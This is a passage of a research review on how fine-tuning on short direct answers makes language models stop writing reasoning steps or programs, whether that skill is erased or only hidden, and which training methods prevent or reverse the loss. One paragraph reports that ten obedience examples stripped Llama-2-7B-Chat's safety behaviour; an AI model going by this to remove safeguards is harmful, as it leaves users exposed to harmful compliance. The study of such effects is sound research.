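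Part of the 15-point fall comes from a limit of 512 tokens per response. The prompt made the instruction-tuned 1.5B model's responses about 50% longer, and the share cut off at the limit, all of which failed, rose from 1.2% to 9.1%. These cut-offs can account for at most about 8 of the 15 points, and the pass rate also dropped among responses that fitted within the limit, from 66.7% to 52.3%. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that the instruction-tuned model treats the comment as an instruction to explain itself, and that the explanation interferes with the code.

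The base model's gain is harder to attribute to reasoning, because the prompt shortened its responses from an average of 317 tokens to 253. The plain-prompt score of 9.8% is also suspiciously low. In the company-code study, Wang and colleagues measured 46.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B before fine-tuning. Almost half of the base model's responses to the plain prompt reached the token limit, so much of the 13.4-point gain may come from a comment that helped the model finish its function. The table is stronger evidence that training changes how a model responds to a request for steps than it is that base models reason better about code.

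This makes damage from direct answers hard to detect in code. A model that stops explaining but still writes functions may score no lower on HumanEval, and a small model may even score higher. Qwen3-8B stopped writing reasoning traces on chemistry questions after the chemistry training, but it still wrote valid traces for about nine in ten EvalPlus problems, so that experiment didn't test how the model writes code without them either.

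### Choosing to write a program

HumanEval and MBPP prompt the model for code, so they don't measure whether it would write a program without being told to. The program scores on table questions have the same limitation. But direct-answer training should most affect whether the model chooses to write a program, because it can always answer a question about a table with a number.

Models can be bad at using code even when they program well. Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *Code-Enabled Language Models Can Outperform Reasoning Models on Diverse Tasks*, gave four models a Python interpreter and let them alternate between writing text and running code. They then had each model solve five practice problems, picked the two solutions that helped it most on the other practice problems, and added them to its prompt as worked examples. They never changed the models' weights.

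One of the eight tasks was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A short program can solve it by trying every combination.

| Model | Task | No interpreter | Interpreter | Interpreter and two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | Countdown | 22.1 | 12.6 | 71.6 |
| | Average of eight tasks | 39.6 | 47.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | Countdown | 94.7 | 37.9 | 87.4 |
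| | Average of eight tasks | 49.8 | 48.3 | 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | Countdown | 5.3 | 47.4 | 100.0 |

DeepSeek V3 did worse at Countdown with an interpreter than without one, but solved most of the problems after seeing two examples, so it must already have been able to write a suitable program. The choice of examples mattered, however. When the researchers picked them only because each had solved its own problem, the model scored 14.7% on Countdown.

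The interpreter does not always help. Qwen 3 30B solved almost every Countdown problem in ordinary text. It solved fewer with the interpreter, and adding examples did not quite make up the difference. Some of the average gain comes from tasks such as correcting typos, where the examples may have helped by showing what a good answer looks like rather than when to use code.

None of these models had been fine-tuned on direct answers, but the setup could be adapted to test models that had. Researchers could give a model table questions and an interpreter before and after the fine-tuning, let it choose how to respond, and count how often it runs a program on questions that need a long calculation. If it stopped running programs but still passed HumanEval, the fine-tuning would have changed its choice of method but not its ability to write code.

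## Is the lost ability erased or only hidden?

A model that stops writing programs or reasoning steps may have lost the skill, or it may still have the skill but no longer select it. An ordinary test score would fall the same way in both cases, but reversing the fall would take different amounts of change. If fine-tuning has erased the skill by overwriting weights it needs, the model has to learn it again, which should take about as much data as the first time. If fine-tuning has only hidden the skill, a change too small to teach it from scratch should bring it back.

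### How an update damages an old skill

The old skill and the new task use many of the same weights. Let $g_{\text{old}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradients of their losses, which point in the directions of steepest increase. One training step on the new task, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$. To a first approximation, the old loss then changes by

$$\Delta \mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

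The old loss falls when the dot product of the gradients is positive, meaning they point in similar directions, and rises when it is negative. Ren and colleagues apply this relation to individual tokens to estimate how learning one changes the model's confidence in another.

The formula can't distinguish erasure from hiding, as an invented model with two weights shows. The weight $c$ controls how often the model starts with steps, and $s$ controls how often its steps lead to the right answer:

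$$P(\text{steps}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c}}, \qquad P(\text{right}\mid\text{steps}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Both probabilities start at 90%. The loss for the old skill is $-\log P(\text{steps}) - \log P(\text{right}\mid\text{steps})$, and its gradient with respect to $(c, s)$ is $(-0.1, -0.1)$. We then train the model on a direct answer with the loss $-\log(1 - P(\text{steps}))$, whose gradient is $(0.9, 0)$. The dot product of the two gradients is $-0.09$, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises the old loss by about 0.009. If the new data had taught bad arithmetic instead, with a gradient of $(0, 0.9)$, the dot product and the estimated rise in the old loss would be the same.

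If either kind of training continues until the affected probability is down to 10%, the model solves only 9% of problems by writing steps. But if we write the first words of the solution for it, the model whose $c$ fell solves 90%, and the model whose $s$ fell solves 10%. Real networks don't cleanly separate the choice and the skill into different weights, so one update will usually affect both.

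The formula also says little about a skill that the model has learned thoroughly, because the old loss is then near a minimum and its gradient is close to zero. The damage depends on the next term in the approximation,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta^2\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H\, g_{\text{new}}$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the old loss curves. In the experiments that lowered Llama-2-7B's MMLU score, Li and colleagues found that the loss surface was sharper where the model had forgotten more. The average of their three sharpness measures was 74.6 before the further training, 76.1 after Open-Platypus and 78.5 after sentence simplification. They measured the surface around each fine-tuned model, and there were only three models, so this fits the formula only loosely.

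Ren and colleagues also distinguish two ways that conflicts can build up. In collision, a few tokens to which the model gave very low probabilities cause large, conflicting updates. In erosion, many weak conflicts push in the same direction, as in the drift away from letter answers. Leaving the most extreme tokens out of the loss protected general abilities more as the learning rate increased, but it still did little to stop that drift.

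### What each recovery test can prove

Researchers can try to restore a skill with increasingly strong interventions. If a weak one works, that is good evidence that the model had the skill all along. The evidence that the skill is gone grows as stronger interventions fail.

| Test | If performance returns | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A different prompt | The skill is still in the weights, which have not changed | Very little, since another prompt might work |
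| Worked examples in the prompt | The skill is there, unless the examples taught it | Little |
| The first words of a step-by-step response | The model can continue a solution, unless those words gave part of it away | The problem goes beyond how the model starts |
| Brief retraining on a few or unrelated examples | The skill was probably there, if a control model gains much less | Fairly good evidence of real loss |
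| Full retraining | Almost nothing without a control | Strong evidence that the skill is gone or never existed |

A retraining test needs a control because retraining can teach the skill from scratch. Suppose a fine-tuned model's accuracy rises from 10% to 60% after retraining on 200 worked problems. If a similar model that never had the skill reaches 55% after the same retraining, the retraining taught most of it. If the control reaches only 15%, the fine-tuned model must have kept some of what it had learned. A good control is a model of the same design and size, such as a checkpoint saved before the model first learned the skill. Such a control is hard to find for programming or arithmetic, since nearly all language models' original training includes plenty of both.

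### Different prompts and worked examples

The idea that prompts can recover lost skills goes back to Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. They proposed that a model implicitly infers its task from the prompt, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. If so, rewording the prompt to look less like the fine-tuning data should bring back the old skill, and they reported recovering lost abilities this way.

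Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, describe a similar process in one equation. For an instruction $i$, a chain of reasoning $r$ and internal capabilities $c_1, c_2, \dots$,

$$P(r \mid i) = \sum_n P(r \mid c_n)\, P(c_n \mid i)$$

Hiding the right capability lowers $P(c_n \mid i)$, while erasing it lowers $P(r \mid c_n)$. Sun and colleagues objected that the evidence for implicit task inference came from synthetic data and small transformers. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless cites the 2024 work as showing that a different prompt restores lost capabilities in language models.

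In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning in controlled settings put a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing capabilities, and that a little further training removed the wrapper.

Worked examples in the prompt helped the steel-frame model but not mT5. Asking Qwen3-1.7B for worked solutions did not help after its legal training. Mendi and Bent tried to restore reasoning in their model trained on single-token decisions by prompting it and by supplying the start of its response. Each attempt lowered its score further and did not recover reasoning that faithfully reflected its decisions.

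### Supplying the start of an answer

Sun and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that required explaining their reasoning and then giving a label. By the end, a model asked whether one sentence follows from another might answer "Health and Wellness", a label from a later task of sorting questions by topic. The researchers then supplied the first part of a correct explanation and let the model finish.

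Performance rose steadily as the models received more of the explanation. To return reliably to its earlier level on two tasks, Llama-2-13B needed 40% of the explanation, Llama-2-7B 50%, Mistral-7B 60% and Qwen2-0.5B 80%. But the researchers found that only the first 20% contained no information about the answer. With that 20%, the 7B and 13B models recovered only part of their performance, so some of the further gain may have come from information about the answer in the added text.

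Sun and colleagues took 100 questions per task that the model had answered correctly before the later training and now got wrong. They used an automatic search to find a meaningless string of characters to add to each instruction. With these strings, the models answered over 90% of these questions correctly, and Mistral-7B got all of them right on one task.

This result is weaker than it looks. The software searched for a separate string for each question, aiming for either the correct answer or the opening of an explanation known to be good. Such a flexible search might also steer a model that had never learned the task to the right label, especially when there are only two or three labels. Sun and colleagues did not test such a model.

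*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) gives a cleaner result for mathematical reasoning. Sheikh briefly fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B-Base on everyday instructions and tested it on 221 competition problems. When left to answer on its own, the model no longer opened its reasoning block and solved about a third of the problems or fewer, down from 74.7% before fine-tuning. When Sheikh inserted the marker that opens this block, the model solved 95.6%, slightly more than the 94.7% it solved with the marker before fine-tuning. The marker contains no mathematics, so the fine-tuning had only hidden the skill.

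Sheikh also fine-tuned the base model on bare answers to short programming puzzles, using twenty updates at a fairly high learning rate. Afterwards, the model still solved 91.7% of the competition problems when its reasoning block was opened for it. The training therefore did little harm to its mathematics as long as something started the reasoning.

### When the first words are not enough

Some of Sheikh's models did much worse. Before training on bare answers, one copy had trained on 579 of the base model's own correct solutions, seeing each about eight times. Another had trained for the same number of updates on 4,480 solutions, seeing each once. Both then solved about 95% of the problems. After training on bare answers, with the reasoning block opened, the copy that had seen each solution once still solved 94.8%, while the copy trained on repeated solutions solved 22.5%. The median response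 from the copy trained on repeated solutions was 103 tokens long, compared with 1,294 for the other copy.

Sheikh then tried stronger interventions on the copy with repeated solutions. When a response ended early or without a marked answer, software added the word "Wait" and let the model continue, up to eight times. Sheikh also tried two kinds of brief retraining. One used the base model's correct solutions to new mathematics problems. The other used its responses to ordinary chat prompts, which showed the form of reasoning with almost no mathematics. The table gives the share of the gap between the two copies that each intervention closed:

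| Intervention | After everyday instructions | After bare answers |
|---|---|---|
| Adding "Wait" | 41% | 6.5% |
| Five updates on mathematics solutions | 98% | About as much |
| Twenty updates on reasoning about other subjects | 98% | 97% |

The results of the test with "Wait" met the criterion for lost competence that Sheikh had set in advance, so on that test alone the skill would have seemed erased. Retraining contradicted that conclusion, because the skill returned after five updates that used only 160 examples. So when prompting and prefilling fail, as they did for Mendi and Bent, the skill may still be there.

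It seems very unlikely that 160 examples could teach a model competition mathematics from nothing. Sheikh did not retrain a model that lacked the skill as a control, but another experiment in the paper gives a rough idea of how much training a new procedure takes. The base model could solve only 0.2% of base-7 multiplication problems within a fixed token limit, and training on 4,480 worked examples raised this to 66.3%. The chat responses contained even less mathematics to learn from, since about 1% to 1.5% of their prompts were worked mathematics word problems.

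Sheikh tested only LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, so some recovery was always possible. Training all the weights might do more lasting harm. The collapse also depended on the earlier repetition. A copy that saw the same 579 problems equally often, but with a new solution each time, did not collapse. The size of the collapse varied widely between runs.

The multiplication skill was more fragile. Every copy of the model lost it after a short, harsh round of instruction training, whether or not the copy had seen repeated solutions. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the skill was erased or only hidden, but the result suggests that a model loses a newly learned procedure more easily than one it had from its original training.

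### Stored facts that come back

Most of the detailed evidence for hiding concerns facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, introduced the term "spurious forgetting" and proposed that

$$\text{task performance} = \text{task alignment} + \text{underlying knowledge}$$

Task alignment is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The plus sign is informal. A model with no alignment can score zero however much it knows, so a product of alignment and knowledge would describe the idea better than a sum.

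Two early observations prompted the work. First, ten training examples that taught Llama-2-7B-Chat to be completely obedient lowered its score on a safety test from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals, written by the original model in response to harmful requests, raised the score to about 99%. Ten refusals can't replace the hundred thousand safety examples in the original training, so some effect of that training must have remained. Second, when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on eight other tasks in sequence, its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes fell to zero and then rebounded during training on later ones.

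For a stricter test, Zheng and colleagues trained a new model from scratch on invented biographies of 100,000 people, which included facts such as their birthdays and employers. They taught it to answer questions about those people, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first tokens of answers about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

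To see what remained, the researchers retrained copies of the model on questions about half of the original people and tested them on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so the retraining could restore the habit of answering such questions but not supply the missing facts. Recovered accuracy was nearly 100% after those first 150 steps and still 96% after more than 60,000. As a control, which most recovery experiments lack, the researchers also ran the test on checkpoints from the original training, including ones from before the model knew the facts.

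The changes in the weights fit the same account. At first, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, and the first 150 steps largely undid the earlier question training. Later changes to the lower layers, the ones nearest the input, were almost at right angles to the earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues explain why such changes needn't destroy information. If a layer computes $Y = WX$ and training changes its weights by $\Delta W$ with $W^{\top}\Delta W = 0$, then

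$$Y^{\top}\Delta Y = X^{\top}W^{\top}\Delta W X = 0$$

The change in the layer's output is at right angles to everything the layer produced before, so the old signal is still there, with a new one added. The full argument assumes a simplified network of linear layers with small weights.

If the disruption starts in the lower layers, freezing them should prevent some of it. When the researchers froze the input embeddings and the lowest seven layers, and stopped training as soon as the model had learned the new questions, accuracy on the old ones was 44% instead of 11%. In the safety experiment, freezing the lowest six layers cut the share of harmful requests the model complied with from 99.8% to 1.2%. But on a task of editing facts in ten batches, freezing six layers lowered the score from 62.5% to 51.5% because the model had less capacity to learn. Most of the drop in accuracy on the biography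 questions also remained with frozen layers, even though nearly all the facts were still recoverable.

### What hides the facts

Palit and colleagues asked what hides the facts, and whether more training on new data alone can reveal them. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, with A's answers drawn from one half of the list of possible answers and B's from the other. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered without any further training on A, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of A declined slowly without first collapsing.

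Their explanation is that questions about different people share a common structure, so learning a new fact also moves the model's internal state for every old one. In a small mathematical model of this process, the state $h_a$ for an old fact changes approximately as

$$\dot{h}_a = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where $\alpha$ is the amount of structure the facts share and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all of them move together and the differences between them survive.

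Suppose the model scores Lyon at 8, Turin at 5 and Osaka at 3 for an old question whose answer is Lyon. If all the new answers are Asian cities, training might add 6 to Osaka's score for every question. Osaka then has the highest score, 9, but Lyon still scores above Turin. Subtracting the 6 puts Lyon back on top. When the researchers subtracted the common part of the change from the trained transformer's scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

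In the small model, recovery also depends on a normalisation layer, which keeps each internal state at a fixed size. A large common shift therefore shrinks the part of the state that identifies an individual fact. This doesn't matter while the new facts are unfamiliar, but once the model has learned them individually, the shift interferes with them too. Training then reverses the shift, which also makes the old facts accessible again.

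The pattern also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. After fine-tuning on invented people with randomly chosen facts, its recall of real facts collapsed and then recovered. After fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered. The researchers think this is because a product's type helps predict its manufacturer, so the common shift stayed useful. Most of the facts were still in the model, though, since removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of them. Removing a random direction of the same size did nothing.

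Direct answers may resemble the products more than the invented people. Starting with a digit helps on every example in a dataset of numerical answers and never interferes with learning which digit is right. If the analogy holds, further training on the same data won't make a model start writing steps again. Palit and colleagues studied only facts, so this is a conjecture.

### How many tokens does the change affect?

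A change in form may need to affect only the first few tokens, since everything the model writes afterwards depends on them. Wang (2025) calls this shallow alignment in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*. Wang scores how well the model's output matches the correct response at each token position, from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-3B after ordinary training, the score fell from 0.85 at the first token to 0.72 at the third, 0.58 at the fifth and 0.42 at the tenth, so it stayed above a threshold of 0.7 for only about three tokens.

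Wang calls forgetting spurious if the model's internal representations have changed little but the score for the first token has fallen below 0.7, and true if the representations have changed by more than a set amount. Wang reports that software can tell the two apart with 86% to 91% accuracy, and that 50 to 100 examples are often enough to reverse spurious forgetting.

The idea fits what happens to the first token in training on short answers, but the evidence is thin for longer responses. The tests involved sorting customer requests and newsgroup posts into categories. Category names are usually only a few tokens long, so it is unclear what a score at the tenth token measures. Wang also describes Zheng and colleagues as tracing the disruption mainly to the output layer, but Zheng and colleagues' own measurements point to the lowest layers. Even if a shift starts with the first few tokens,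 correcting those tokens may not be enough, as the copy with repeated solutions showed in Sheikh's experiment.

### From hidden to lost

Erasure and hiding can occur together, and longer training can change the balance between them. In the biography experiment, hiding accounted for nearly all of the fall in the first 150 steps, but by the end of training, retraining could no longer recover about 4% of the answers. Palit and colleagues also found that a shift shared across facts came quickly and was reversible, while changes specific to each fact built up slowly and did lasting harm. For facts, then, there is direct evidence that a model can first lose access to its knowledge and later lose the knowledge itself.

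The evidence on learning rates is less clear. Wang lists high learning rates and many epochs among the causes of true forgetting, but Wang's main experiments used one learning rate and three epochs per task, so they don't test the effect of either. Palit and colleagues found that higher learning rates made the initial collapse deeper. Part of the extra decline reversed once the model had learned the new facts, so a deeper collapse doesn't prove that the ability was erased.

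Sheikh compared training at two learning rates while keeping the product of learning rate and number of updates the same. The first-order formula predicts equal damage at both rates. After sixty updates on everyday instructions at the lower rate, however, the copy with repeated solutions had lost 13.1 points more than the other copy, and after twenty updates at three times that rate, it had lost 36.2 points more. The second-order term grows with the square of the learning rate, so at the higher rate it would be nine times as large per update, or three times as large in total over a third as many updates. The observed ratio is 2.8. The close match may be luck, since the experiment measured accuracy rather than loss and didn't use plain gradient descent. Brief retraining recovered nearly all of the larger drop as well, so the higher rate had mostly hidden more of the skill rather than erased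 it.

### Do the findings apply to reasoning and code?

The best-controlled experiments, by Zheng and colleagues and by Palit and colleagues, tested stored facts. Sun and colleagues and Wang studied classification tasks. Only Sheikh's experiment applied several of the recovery tests to mathematical reasoning. Its results, like those on facts, indicate that a collapse can be almost entirely reversible. Twist and colleagues found high accuracy whenever the chemistry-trained Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace, which is also consistent with a reversible collapse but is weaker evidence than a recovery test.

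A working trace doesn't prove that the model's ability to reason has returned. After Li and colleagues repaired the steel-frame model's traces, switching reasoning on still didn't clearly improve its results. The explanations may have taught the model to write out reasoning without using it, or reasoning may never have helped with that task.

A small amount of real erasure may also damage reasoning more than factual recall. Recalling a birthday takes one step, so a model that forgets 4% of birthdays loses only 4% of its answers. But a 20-step solution fails if any step is wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time, the whole solution is right about 82% of the time, and at 95% per step, only about 36%. A mild loss could therefore look severe, because a fine-tuned model could still do every kind of step and yet fail most long problems.

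None of these recovery tests isolates the ability to write programs. The same reasoning suggests that much of the lost coding ability could also be hidden rather than erased, particularly where coding scores fell to zero after a short round of training on labels. But programming is harder to test this way than recall of a fact such as a birthday, because any program used for retraining also teaches programming. TableLlama's limited recovery, for instance, could mean that fine-tuning erased the skill or that the model never had it.

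## How can the loss be prevented or reversed?

In the recovery tests, brief retraining often restored much of what fine-tuning had seemed to destroy. A remedy may therefore only need to keep the model writing steps or programs while it learns the new task. Researchers have tried changing the training data, the loss function, the weights and the way people use the finished model. Most of them studied damage from training on longer responses, so we often have to infer how a method would work when the training response is only a short answer such as "4,214".

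### Putting the steps back into the data

The most direct remedy is to train on responses that contain steps or programs. For example, Abed and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct turn raw programming material into clear tasks, each with step-by-step reasoning and three candidate programs with tests. They ran the candidates and kept the first one that passed its tests, or dropped the task if none did. Training Phi-2 on 25,000 of these examples raised its HumanEval score from 45.7% to 56.1%, while training on 5,000 raised it to 54.3%. The largest run took up to 12 hours on one GPU.

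When the same model writes a program and its tests, it may misread the task in both, and the tests can then pass a wrong program. An organisation with question-answer pairs can check programs more reliably by comparing each one's output with the known answer.

Short answers can stay in the training data if each prompt specifies the form of the answer. A lookup question might end with "Answer with a single number", and a calculation question with "Write a Python program". The model can then lower its loss on both kinds of example only by following the instruction. This may be how a small set of mixed examples kept LLaVA-NeXT able to reason on request.

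An instruction is unlikely to help if every training prompt contains the same one. A fixed worked example in every prompt did not protect mT5's trivia score, whereas ProMoT's trained soft prompt did. Protection may also be limited to prompts like those in training. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, changing the labels around the question moved the interference to other prompts. It therefore seems sensible to include some calculation questions that have worked responses but no instruction about form. Abed and colleagues did not mix their examples with short answers, so their results don't show how many worked examples a model would need.

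### Letting the model write its own training responses

Training on worked solutions can also do damage if their wording differs too much from the model's own. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to avoid this. In Self-Output, the model writes up to 32 responses to each training question, and software keeps those that agree with the reference solution. In Rephrase, the model rewrites the reference solution in its own style. Masking keeps the original text but leaves some tokens out of the training loss.

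The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Changes are relative to the model's score before training. The other tasks cover mathematics, code, database queries and science questions.

| Trained on | Responses | Change on that task | Average change on other tasks | GPU time to prepare the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Original solutions | −2.23% | −34.71% | None |
| | Self-Output | +1.55% | +3.09% | 16.8 hours |
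| | Rephrase | −9.58% | −5.32% | 37 minutes |
| | Masking | +3.20% | −0.16% | 4.5 minutes |
| MATH | Original solutions | −17.83% | −14.12% | None |
| | Self-Output | +9.55% | +0.31% | At least 2 days |
| | Rephrase | +4.78% | −1.09% | 29 minutes |
| | Masking | +6.37% | −0.30% | 7 minutes |

Self-Output suits question-answer pairs because software can decide which responses to keep by checking only the final answer. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, eight attempts give a 94% chance of at least one correct response. But questions the model can never solve drop out of the training data, and these may be the ones the organisation most wants it to learn. The method also keeps responses that reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

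Training a model on its own correct responses may not prevent the loss if those responses are generated only once. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. Models trained on the starting model's correct responses lost more on other tasks than models trained to a similar level by reinforcement learning. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced the loss. One reason may be that the model changes during the first pass, so its old responses no longer match what it would write.

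In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) generate new responses throughout training, using the model in two roles. The "student" is given only the question and writes a response. The "teacher", a slowly updated copy of the same model, is also given the example response from the data and an instruction to give its own response, including its thinking. At each token of the student's response, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. For the airline question, the teacher would be given "4,214" but could still assign high probability to tokens that set up the two divisions.

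They tested this on Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, using medical examples without reasoning traces. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%. The average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 with ordinary fine-tuning, and to 4,180 with self-distillation. An average of 3,273 tokens means the model had not switched entirely to direct answers, so this loss was milder than the collapses that Twist and colleagues found.

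Self-distillation also protected code-writing in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 65.8% on HumanEval before training:

| Trained on | HumanEval after ordinary fine-tuning | HumanEval after self-distillation | New task after ordinary fine-tuning | New task after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 54.8 | 68.9 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| Using software tools | 50.0 | 68.3 | 63.2 | 70.6 |
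| Medical questions | 62.1 | 67.7 | 35.5 | 40.2 |

Self-distillation needs about 2.5 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning and takes about four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt. On science questions, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by seven points with a 14B model and four points with a 7B model, but did worse with a 3B model. Shenfeld and colleagues also struggled to use it to make a non-reasoning model write explicit reasoning, so it looks better at preserving reasoning than at restoring it.

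Self-distillation can also weaken reasoning when the teacher model is shown the answer. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, found that it lowered mathematical performance by up to 40% in models including Qwen3-8B and a version of Olmo-3-7B. They traced the fall to a loss of expressed uncertainty. A teacher that is shown the solution is less likely to write "wait, let me check that", so the student learns to stop checking its work and does worse on unfamiliar problems. The harm was greatest when the teacher saw a lot of information and the training covered few kinds of task. A final answer alone contains less information than a full solution, so showing the teacher only the answer may do less harm, but anyone using the method should test it on problems unlike the training data.

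### Leaving improbable tokens out of the loss

Masking leaves the training text unchanged but excludes some of its tokens from training. The starting model first processes each reference solution once, assigning a probability to every token. Wu and colleagues masked tokens with a perplexity (one divided by the probability) above 2.5, meaning those with a probability below 40%. This excluded about 20% to 24% of the tokens. The remaining tokens still teach the task, but they no longer train the model towards wording it would rarely produce.

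As the table shows, masking protected other tasks about as well as Self-Output did, but took a few minutes of GPU time instead of many hours. Masking had similar results with Gemma 2 2B. A related method, which protected Qwen3-8B's reasoning traces on chemistry questions, masks an empty reasoning block. It selects tokens by their role in the template rather than by their probability.

With bare answers, however, masking might leave almost nothing to learn. In the invented example from the start of this report, the model gives "4" a probability of 0.02 as the first token, so the token's perplexity is 50 and masking would exclude it from the loss. The later digits might be just as improbable if the model hasn't done the calculation. The model would then behave as before mainly because it had received no useful training. Wu and colleagues tested masking on full solutions and programs, where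 most tokens are predictable from earlier ones.

A higher cut-off would keep more of the answer in the loss, but it would also push the model towards starting its response with a digit. Masking is therefore a low-effort option for worked solutions written by people or another model, but it works poorly for bare answers.

### Using the answers as rewards

A question-answer pair can also be used to test a program, so the model never has to copy the answer. The model writes code, an interpreter or database runs it, and training makes that code more likely if the result matches the answer.

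Kulkarni and Srikumar (2025), in *Reinforcing Code Generation*, used reinforcement learning to train SQLCoder-7B to answer questions about athletes' careers by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. The model received each question with a description of the database's tables. A query that failed to run scored −100. A query that ran scored 1, plus up to 100 for a partly correct result and another 1,000 for an exact match. After training on 2,961 questions, the model's exact-match accuracy rose from 31.49% to 49.83%, close to the 52.08% of a version ten times its size. On hard questions, accuracy rose from 13.27% to 27.53%. The share of queries that failed to run fell from 25.43% to 14.71%.

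A model could earn the reward with a query that returns the right result by luck. To check for this, the researchers changed facts in the database, such as years and types of medal, and asked the questions again. The trained model scored 47.07% on this version and the original model scored 29.18%, so most of the gain remained.

The sizes of these rewards matter less than they seem to. The method compares responses to the same question by computing

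$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$, and $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The model wrote only two responses per question. With two different rewards, each is exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so $A_i$ is +1 for the better response and −1 for the worse one, whether the rewards are 1,101 and 1 or 1 and −100. If both rewards are equal, neither response gets any push from them.

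Execution rewards that compare two responses are a problem for a model that has stopped writing code. If it answers every question with a bare number, both responses fail to run, and it learns nothing from the comparison. Of the two models Kulkarni and Srikumar studied, SQLCoder was already a code specialist, and CodeGemma-7B wrote fewer invalid queries after training but was no more accurate. TableLlama also gained relatively little from TabCodeRL, a similar method. Execution rewards therefore make more sense as a second stage, once the model writes runnable programs and sometimes gets the right answer. Kulkarni and Srikumar did not report how the training affected other abilities.

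### Why learning from its own outputs may protect a model

Reinforcement learning, self-distillation and repeated Self-Output all train a model on responses that it has recently written. Researchers call this on-policy training. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that it causes less forgetting because it changes the model's output distribution less. They measure the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution $q$ and an original distribution $p$ over responses $y$, it is

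$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Suppose, for example, that a model gives a correct worked solution to a question 24% of the time, a correct bare answer 1% of the time, and a wrong response the other 75%. If training removes the wrong responses and scales up the correct ones proportionally, 96% of the model's responses will be worked solutions, and its divergence from the original model will be $\log(1/0.25)$, or about 1.4. If the model instead learns to give only the bare answer, the divergence will be $\log(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6. Both trained models always answer this question correctly, but the second has moved much further from the original and no longer writes steps.

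*RL's Razor* proves that scaling up the probabilities of the model's own correct responses is the smallest change, in this sense, that makes it always correct. In a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest fully correct distribution that the model can represent. Supervised fine-tuning instead moves the model toward the training responses, however far they are from its own.

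The experiments support the link between divergence and forgetting. Divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition network and 71% in language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58% in the small network. The experiments measured divergence from the original model to the new one, while the proof uses the opposite direction, but both directions predicted forgetting well in the small network.

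The training algorithm seems to matter less than the responses used for training. Shenfeld and colleagues constructed the set of correct labels closest to the small network's original outputs, and ordinary supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training only on correct responses newly generated by the model, with no penalty for wrong ones, protected other abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues do not know why a larger divergence from the original model on one task harms performance on others, and they had not tested the largest models.

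Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training depends on the shape of the model's starting distribution. In a simulation where the model was a single bell curve, reinforcement learning lost 0.70 of the old curve, compared with 0.64 for supervised training. When the model had separate curves for old and new behaviour, supervised training lost 0.12 of the old curve, while reinforcement learning left it largely intact. Language models are probably closer to the second case because they can respond in many different ways.

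On-policy training preserves the model's existing mix of responses. If a fine-tuned model gives a correct bare answer 60% of the time and a correct worked solution 1% of the time, reinforcing its correct responses will still leave it with almost no worked solutions. On-policy training is therefore better at preventing the loss than reversing it.

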